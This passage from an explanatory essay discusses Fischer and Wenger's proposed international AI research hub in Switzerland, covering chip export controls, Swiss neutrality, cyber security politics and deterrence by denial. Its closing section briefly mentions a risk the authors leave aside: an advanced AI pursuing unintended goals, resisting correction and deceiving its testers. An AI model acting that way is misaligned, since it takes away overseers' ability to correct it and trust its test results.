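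Companies now do most frontier research and keep their strongest models private until release, so the hub's researchers might end up studying the dangers of older systems. Companies have let Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, test models before release since 2024. But those companies want good relations with the British government, and they might be less willing to give access to an institution with Chinese staff. The hub could still do useful work on published models, as Maina did with GraphCast.

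Washington has a more direct hold over any such laboratory through computer chips. In 2023 Fischer cited the new American export controls on China's semiconductor industry as evidence that cooperation on AI had become harder. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a similar rule that divided countries by how far it trusted them with advanced AI chips, and it left Switzerland off the most trusted list. CH++'s *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential* gives the resulting Swiss quota for 2025 to 2027 as 790 million units of processing performance, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for the whole country, companies included. Alps has a little over 10,000 comparable chips, so the quota would have left room for a modest hub but probably not for a frontier laboratory.

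The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before countries had to comply. A hub could protect itself by concentrating on research that needs little compute, or by negotiating an exemption before anyone signed its founding treaty. It could not rely on Swiss self-sufficiency. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs EPFL's AI centre, told Swissinfo in 2025 that control over the whole supply chain was "completely impossible" for such a small country. The Swiss government was then planning to cut its research and innovation budgets.

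AI research can lead to commercial products within months, unlike most discoveries about fundamental particles. This gives companies a reason to poach the hub's staff and governments a reason to withhold its findings from other countries. The EU's planners accept this, and their centre would develop technology for the market as well as do basic research. But CERN set an encouraging precedent in 1993, when it gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee had invented there. This suggests that a public laboratory can share an invention of enormous commercial value, at least if it does so before others recognise that value.

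Europe's plans may also compete with the hub for money and members. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that she wanted to repeat CERN's success in AI. A Commission spokeswoman then told Swissinfo that the initiative was normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, feared that the EU would treat AI as a strategic field, as it does cyber security, and shut out non-members. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations was more hopeful, because nobody had yet chosen the locations. Swiss universities had also rejoined the EU's research programmes in January 2025.

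Exclusion would hurt those universities more than it would weaken the case for the hub, since Fischer and Wenger counted Switzerland's position outside the EU as an advantage. Funding is the practical difficulty, because European governments would have to pay for both institutions but would control only one.

### Is Switzerland still neutral enough to host it?

The law of neutrality forbids Switzerland to give military support to countries at war, according to the Swiss FDFA's *Neutrality and security policy* (2026), but that ban does not cover economic sanctions. After Russia attacked Ukraine in 2022, Switzerland adopted most of the EU's sanctions, and the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* presents this as compatible with neutrality. In August 2022, however, Russia's foreign ministry refused to let Switzerland represent Ukrainian interests in Moscow, saying the Swiss were no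 longer neutral. Even if Switzerland's position is legally sound, a hub would need the states it invites to believe that its host is neutral.

Opponents of the sanctions tried to add a stricter neutrality rule to the Swiss constitution. It would have barred Switzerland from imposing sanctions on countries at war unless the UN had imposed them first, with an exception for measures against evasion. On 27 September 2026, 70.1 percent of voters and every canton rejected the proposal, according to New Vision's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026). Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said the result was not a vote against neutrality and that the government could keep deciding on sanctions case by case.

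The stricter rule would have suited Russia and China well as possible members of a hub. Each can veto UN sanctions, so each could have been nearly certain that Switzerland would never impose any on it. Under the existing policy they have no such assurance, and Switzerland might one day freeze a payment or block an equipment shipment involving one of their researchers. Western governments would probably have trusted a strictly neutral Switzerland less, and opponents of the initiative called it "pro-Russian".

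Switzerland's neutrality may already make Washington trust it less. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University told Swissinfo that neutrality helped explain the 2025 chip decision, since Switzerland is outside NATO and might be as friendly to China as to the United States. Neutrality can't be the whole explanation, because Ireland, which is also neutral and outside NATO, was on the trusted list.

Some Swiss contributors to the summit preparations would rather promote the country's "structural credibility" than its neutrality, which they see as only a diplomatic posture. In submissions to GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace in April 2026, they argued that this credibility is the deeper asset, earned through durable institutions such as the national bank, the financial regulator FINMA and the federal system. The consultation was not a representative survey, and neutrality was still among the strengths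 that contributors named most often. FINMA is also an odd example, since it was supervising Credit Suisse when the bank collapsed in 2023. But the argument suits a laboratory, whose members would depend on Swiss courts, contracts and visas every day, and on Swiss neutrality mainly in a crisis.

A research body might also get its independence from its finances instead of a neutral host. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes an institute located away from political capitals, with an irrevocable endowment so that no funder could influence its research. It points out that the American government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute within two years, and that Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. Fischer and Wenger's hub would depend on annual contributions, which a displeased government could stop paying. But the proposed institute would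 study companies, regulators and incentives, which is cheap compared with training models. A laboratory as expensive as CERN would need an endowment of about CHF 31 billion if it drew 4 percent a year.

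## How does the hub fit Wenger's wider writing on technology and security?

Two years after the hub paper, Fischer and Wenger (2021) wrote about AI again, this time for other scholars, in *Artificial Intelligence, Forward‐Looking Governance and the Future of Security*, published in the Swiss Political Science Review. They argued that anyone who studies AI and power should borrow from science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how technology and society shape each other. Security scholars have traditionally concentrated on states, and STS adds the engineers, companies and officials whose daily work determines what a technology does.

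They took two concepts from the field. The "micro-politics of design and development" refers to the choices people make while building a technology, which can have political effects even when no government is involved. For example, engineers who write software to flag suspicious luggage must decide how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer weapons, and every airport that buys the software inherits their decision. "Co-production" is the idea that technology and political order shape each other as they develop. A government that fears falling behind in AI pays for more research, the money changes what researchers build, and the new systems change what governments fear.

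Fischer and Wenger end the article with Switzerland, using the concepts to show what traditional approaches miss. Measures of state power such as soldiers, budgets and chips would suggest that the country matters little to AI, but they leave out influence gained through design choices. Apertus, the Swiss language model released four years after the article, is an example. Its developers published the means to reconstruct its training data, so a foreign ministry can examine it far more closely than it can most commercial models, and this gave Switzerland a little influence.

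Fischer and Wenger's own work is a Swiss example of co-production. A December 2019 report by the Swiss defence ministry (Eidgenössisches Departement für Verteidigung, 2019) lists a commissioned CSS study on AI, technological change and security policy. CSS completed the study in April 2019, a month after the hub paper appeared, and based it partly on that paper. The study is not public, and its listing is not evidence that the government considered building the hub. But through the study, the two scholars' account of AI became part of what Swiss officials knew while they were working out a policy on AI.

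The 2021 article's abstract does not mention the hub, but its argument supports including social scientists and humanities scholars in the laboratory, as Fischer and Wenger had wanted. If design choices are political, the best time to discuss them is before the engineers have finished. The argument also suggests that the hub would have little influence, because companies make the design choices that affect the most people, and the hub's researchers would not take part in those decisions.

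### Who is responsible for cyber security?

Wenger applied the same approach to computer networks with Myriam Dunn Cavelty, the deputy head of research and teaching at CSS. In *Cyber Security Politics*, Dunn Cavelty and Wenger call cyber security a "wicked problem" because people disagree about what the problem is, its parts keep changing, and no solution is final. They blame unpredictable technical change and fragmented political authority. Governments hand tasks to local authorities, international bodies and companies, and divide the rest among increasingly specialised agencies.

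Technical change and fragmentation reinforce each other, as the book's chapter on outer space illustrates. The United States and other countries changed their laws to let private investors into space projects, and companies learned to build smaller and more efficient satellites. More services on the ground then began to depend on satellites, and more states wanted them for their armed forces and intelligence agencies. Each step created new targets and gave more people a say in protecting them.

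During the Cold War, states paid for most nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and security concerns dominated its development. Wenger's early books deal with that period, when a few governments owned the dangerous weapons and could sign a treaty about them. In the 1990s, companies took the lead in digital technology. A government can post soldiers outside a power station, but it may now have to ask one company to fix the station's software and another to install the fix.

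Dunn Cavelty and Wenger conclude that governments, companies and citizens share responsibility for security and keep renegotiating who does what. According to Stefan Steiger's chapter, Germany's federal government first left companies mainly responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and later strengthened its own supervision. Companies' business depends on people trusting digital technology, but each company also has a reason to keep its data and algorithms secret.

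In their conclusion, Dunn Cavelty and Wenger extend this analysis to AI and quantum computing. Great powers treat these technologies as strategic resources and so enter a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. When Western governments restrict China's access to their technology, for example, China has more reason to build its own, which those governments then take as proof that they were right to worry. Dunn Cavelty and Wenger cite the hub paper for part of this diagnosis, but they do not propose the hub, or anything like it, as a remedy. They had no particular need to do so in a chapter on cyber security, although it was an obvious opportunity.

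The book also gives reasons to distrust talk of technological races. Jon Lindsay of the Georgia Institute of Technology examines the fear that whoever first builds a powerful quantum computer will read everyone else's secrets. He points out that cryptographers are already developing codes to withstand such a machine, and that spies have usually succeeded through human carelessness rather than better mathematics. Matteo Bonfanti of CSS finds it hard to predict whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, since most of the tools serve both.

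If exaggerated beliefs help drive a race, changing those beliefs could slow it. This supports Fischer and Wenger's hope that founding a hub would signal that AI's course is not yet settled. But that signal would have to compete with messages from companies and ministries that benefit from talk of a race.

### Who would enforce the norms?

Governments have struggled to agree on rules for cyberspace, and some companies have tried to develop them instead. Jacqueline Eggenschwiler's chapter describes how Microsoft, Siemens, Telefónica and the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab tried to promote norms of responsible behaviour. The companies converged on several shared principles and got them into international negotiations, but cyberspace did not become much safer.

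Dunn Cavelty and Wenger call the great powers the "ultimate enforcers". Companies, academics and civil society can draft and improve norms, but the norms will have little effect until the most powerful states agree to observe them. This is a serious problem for a purely advisory hub, even if governments found its rules easier to accept because no rival had written them.

The book's closest parallel to the hub is a proposed international body that would establish who carried out a cyberattack. Brenden Kuerbis and three co-authors compare several versions and find the same obstacles in most of them. Security companies sell this kind of investigation and might not want to do it for free. A government might also refuse to finance an organisation that could expose its own spies. The hub would require similar sacrifices, since companies would have to share expertise they profit from and states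 would have to pay for research that might help a rival.

Kuerbis and his co-authors observe that international bodies often establish their neutrality through the professionalism of their participants. Fischer and Wenger put more weight on the host country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is in The Hague, in a NATO country, yet Kuerbis and his co-authors say it has kept global trust in its forensic work. It supplements its own independent laboratory with more than 20 certified laboratories in many countries. An AI hub could copy this by having laboratories in rival states check one another's results, which might reassure a Chinese official more than Swiss neutrality would. The regional branches that Fischer and Wenger suggested could be a start.

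The book's argument for cooperation in cyberspace applies less well to the hub. Dunn Cavelty and Wenger write that states "must cooperate to compete" there, because even enemies use the same network and have to accept its limits. AI gives rivals less reason to cooperate, because a company can train a model without sharing any working system with its competitors. The hub would therefore have to create the kind of common interest that internet users already had.

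### Can researchers advise governments about the future?

The hub's advisers would often have to discuss systems that did not exist yet. Wenger had considered this kind of advice in *The Politics and Science of Prevision* (2020), a book that grew out of a 2016 CSS workshop. "Prevision" means using knowledge about the future in policy. In the book, Wenger, Jasper and Dunn Cavelty argue that visions of the future and political orders evolve together. An old forecast is therefore informative even if it was wrong, because it records what people at the time feared and thought possible.

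They also explain why scientists and politicians so often disappoint each other. Scientists keep questioning what they know, whereas politicians need to end a dispute and use whatever knowledge helps them do it. Officials under time pressure want certainty and simple rules. If a minister had to decide within days whether to allow a new kind of AI in hospitals and asked the hub for advice, the honest answer might be a range of probabilities and a list of things nobody had tested.

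*Cyber Security Politics* describes war games that Miguel Gomez and Christopher Whyte ran with participants from Taiwan, the Philippines and the United States, who had to respond to a cyberattack without knowing exactly who was behind it or why. The participants simplified the task by comparing it with familiar situations that had nothing to do with computers. Their reactions also varied with their national background, including how civilian and military authorities relate to each other in their home countries.

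These findings support Fischer and Wenger's wish for an international and interdisciplinary staff, since people from one country or profession may all make the same bad comparison. They also mean that, besides good research, the hub would need people who could turn uncertain findings into advice without making them sound certain, a job Fischer and Wenger did not plan for. Wenger has continued to work on the problem. The Center for Security Studies' *Book Chapters* lists a 2026 chapter by him and three colleagues that offers a model for collaboration between science and policy.

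### Deterrence by denial

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to do something. Punishment works by threatening a cost afterwards, and denial by making the act less likely to succeed or less worthwhile. Per Concordiam's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* gives the example of protecting a parked car. Suppose a thief thinks there is an even chance of getting away with a laptop worth CHF 1,000, an average gain of CHF 500. A better lock that cuts the chance to one in ten reduces this to CHF 100, and taking the laptop indoors reduces it to nothing. Those are forms of denial. A heavier fine leaves the expected gain alone and raises the price of being caught. (A camera can do both, since it may put the thief off and also help the police to find him.)

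Wenger has edited two books on deterrence with Alex Wilner of Carleton University in Ottawa. *Deterring Terrorism* (2012) challenged an assumption many people made after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that terrorists could not be deterred, especially those willing to die. In it, Wenger and Wilner tried to identify when and where deterrence could work and to find ways of measuring whether it had. A suicide bomber may not fear punishment but may still care about failing, so the subject leads naturally to deterrence by denial.

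Wilner and Wenger's second book, *Deterrence by Denial* (2021), concentrates on denial. They argue that punishment overshadowed it during the Cold War because nuclear weapons and missiles made retaliation much easier than defence. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) cites them on this neglect and calls it a missed opportunity, now that military competition has spread to more domains.

Critics doubt that anyone can show that denial deters attacks. In Strategic Studies Quarterly, Richard Marsh objects that the book's case studies do not connect defences to enemies' decisions. Dima Adamsky's chapter describes how Israel improved its missile and civil defences, but it does not show that any enemy called off an attack because of them. Marsh has the same complaint about Jonathan Trexel's chapter on Japanese missile defence and North Korea. He thinks the editors' framework is of little use to officials and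 asks for longer histories that could rule out other explanations. The objection is fair, but it also applies to deterrence by punishment, because there is seldom a record of why an attack did not happen.

Marsh prefers the two most sceptical chapters. John Sawyer argues that denial is not really deterrence, and would call it dissuasion, because it involves no threat. A lock, for example, works the same way whatever the thief does next. Martin Libicki is pessimistic about denial in cyberspace because attackers do most of their work beforehand, strike when they feel ready, and can find out how good a defence is only by trying to break it. Wenger and Dunn Cavelty nevertheless report, in their conclusion to *Cyber Security Politics*, that attention has shifted from punishment to denial for less serious cyberattacks. The two positions are compatible, since a strong defence still limits the damage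 from an attacker it failed to discourage.

Denial would suit a neutral hub better than punishment. The hub could not threaten anybody, but it could find weaknesses in AI systems and publish fixes, which would help every member defend itself. Fischer and Wenger did not describe the hub in these terms, and the idea is risky because a published weakness also helps attackers until somebody repairs it. Success would be hard to measure here too. If governments became more cautious about AI after the hub opened, its founders would find it very hard to prove they had caused the change.

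### International order and neutrality since 2022

The introduction to *Cyber Security Politics* (Dunn Cavelty and Wenger, 2022) was published on 16 February 2022, according to ETH Zurich's record, eight days before Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The editors had finished the manuscript in the second half of 2021, so their view of international order predates the war. They thought great-power rivalry had already returned, and they wanted the rivals to reach at least a tacit understanding about spying. Unlike interfering in another country's elections or stealing its companies' secrets, some espionage can keep the peace, because a government that can see its opponent's preparations is less likely to panic.

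They found two modest signs of progress. China and the United States had agreed in 2015 not to conduct or support economic cyber espionage, and Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin had recently agreed to expert talks on which targets should be off limits. But they thought a diplomatic breakthrough was highly unlikely any time soon, because authoritarian governments want to control what their citizens can read, while democracies want to protect privacy and intellectual property. The invasion made an understanding between Washington and Moscow even less likely.

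This view of order suggests that rival states might accept a few narrow limits on AI long before they would share a laboratory. A state can follow a tacit limit even if it distrusts the others that follow it, but joining the hub would require it to contribute money, send researchers and share the results.

The conclusion to *Cyber Security Politics* does not mention Swiss neutrality, which the hub paper treated as an asset for a host. CSS also studies Swiss opinion on such matters with ETH Zurich's military academy, and Swissinfo reports that 53 percent of respondents to one survey favoured closer ties with NATO, compared with a ten-year average of about 43 percent. Those figures measure public opinion, not Wenger's own views.

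### AI questions that Wenger leaves aside

In the hub paper and *Cyber Security Politics*, Wenger and his co-authors do not discuss loss of control, the possibility that an advanced AI system would pursue goals its developers never intended and resist correction. They also do not consider how to detect a model that deceives its testers, or what would happen if AI began to speed up its own development.

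The hub's work on technical safety could have included all of these, but Fischer and Wenger did not say that it should. This omission does not show whether Wenger thinks such dangers are real. It does leave a gap in the plan, because most of the safeguards they borrowed from diplomacy concern which people and governments may use the laboratory's work, and a system that its own developers could not control would need different safeguards.
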